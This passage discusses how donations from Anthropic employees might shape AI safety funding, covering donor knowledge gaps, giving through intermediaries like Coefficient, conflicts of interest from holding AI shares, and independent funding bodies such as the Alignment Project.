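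Donors with full-time jobs may rely heavily on reputation. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Kat Rosqueta, who runs a centre for philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, sees an "ignorance gap" among people who have been busy building careers in technology. A donor with a week to choose among twenty safety groups might well pick the ones that have a famous report or that a friend recommended.

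Rosqueta was talking about philanthropy in general, and Anthropic's engineers probably know more about AI research than most grantmakers do. Some could recognise good technical work that has had no publicity. Geneva Global also expects many of the new donors to favour effective altruism and to want hard evidence that a programme is cost-effective. If so, they would probably reward measurable results more than publicity or good stories. That would help groups whose work is easy to measure, but theorists might still struggle.

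Donors without the time to investigate could give through Coefficient or a similar organisation. Reich recommends this to rich people who want to be effective and spend everything in their lifetimes without hiring a large staff. Experts would then choose the grants, but the field could again end up dependent on a few funders. Berger expects new donors to follow the lead of established organisations like his with well under half of their money.

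Donors who own AI shares may also prefer research that doesn't threaten the companies' value. Transformer, a newsletter funded mainly by Coefficient, suggests that groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible could gain a lot, while PauseAI and MIRI probably won't. If thousands of donors each slightly favoured evaluations over campaigns for a halt, the field would shift towards evaluations without anyone telling researchers what to say. METR, which refuses such money, could grow more slowly than evaluators that accept it.

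These donors may not behave this way. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic and still gave to MIRI. But he and Tuna had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't personally profit from it, according to a spokesperson cited by KQED. Many Anthropic employees will keep some of their shares, and will also have colleagues and careers to consider.

Gifts of AI shares also tie safety budgets to the market. TNW points out that if the shares fell sharply, money for scrutinising AI companies would shrink just as the case for scrutiny grew. Anthropic's shares fell by about a tenth between the close of their first day of trading and 23 November. A nonprofit can sell donated shares as soon as it gets them, but that protects only gifts it has already received.

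An independent body between the donor and the researchers would deal with more of the problem. OpenAI, for example, gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute created to fund independent research. If the fund's managers choose the grants, a researcher who criticises OpenAI has less to fear. But managers who hope for another gift may still avoid embarrassing the company. They would be freer if the donor gave everything at once, as Buterin did with the Future of Life Institute.
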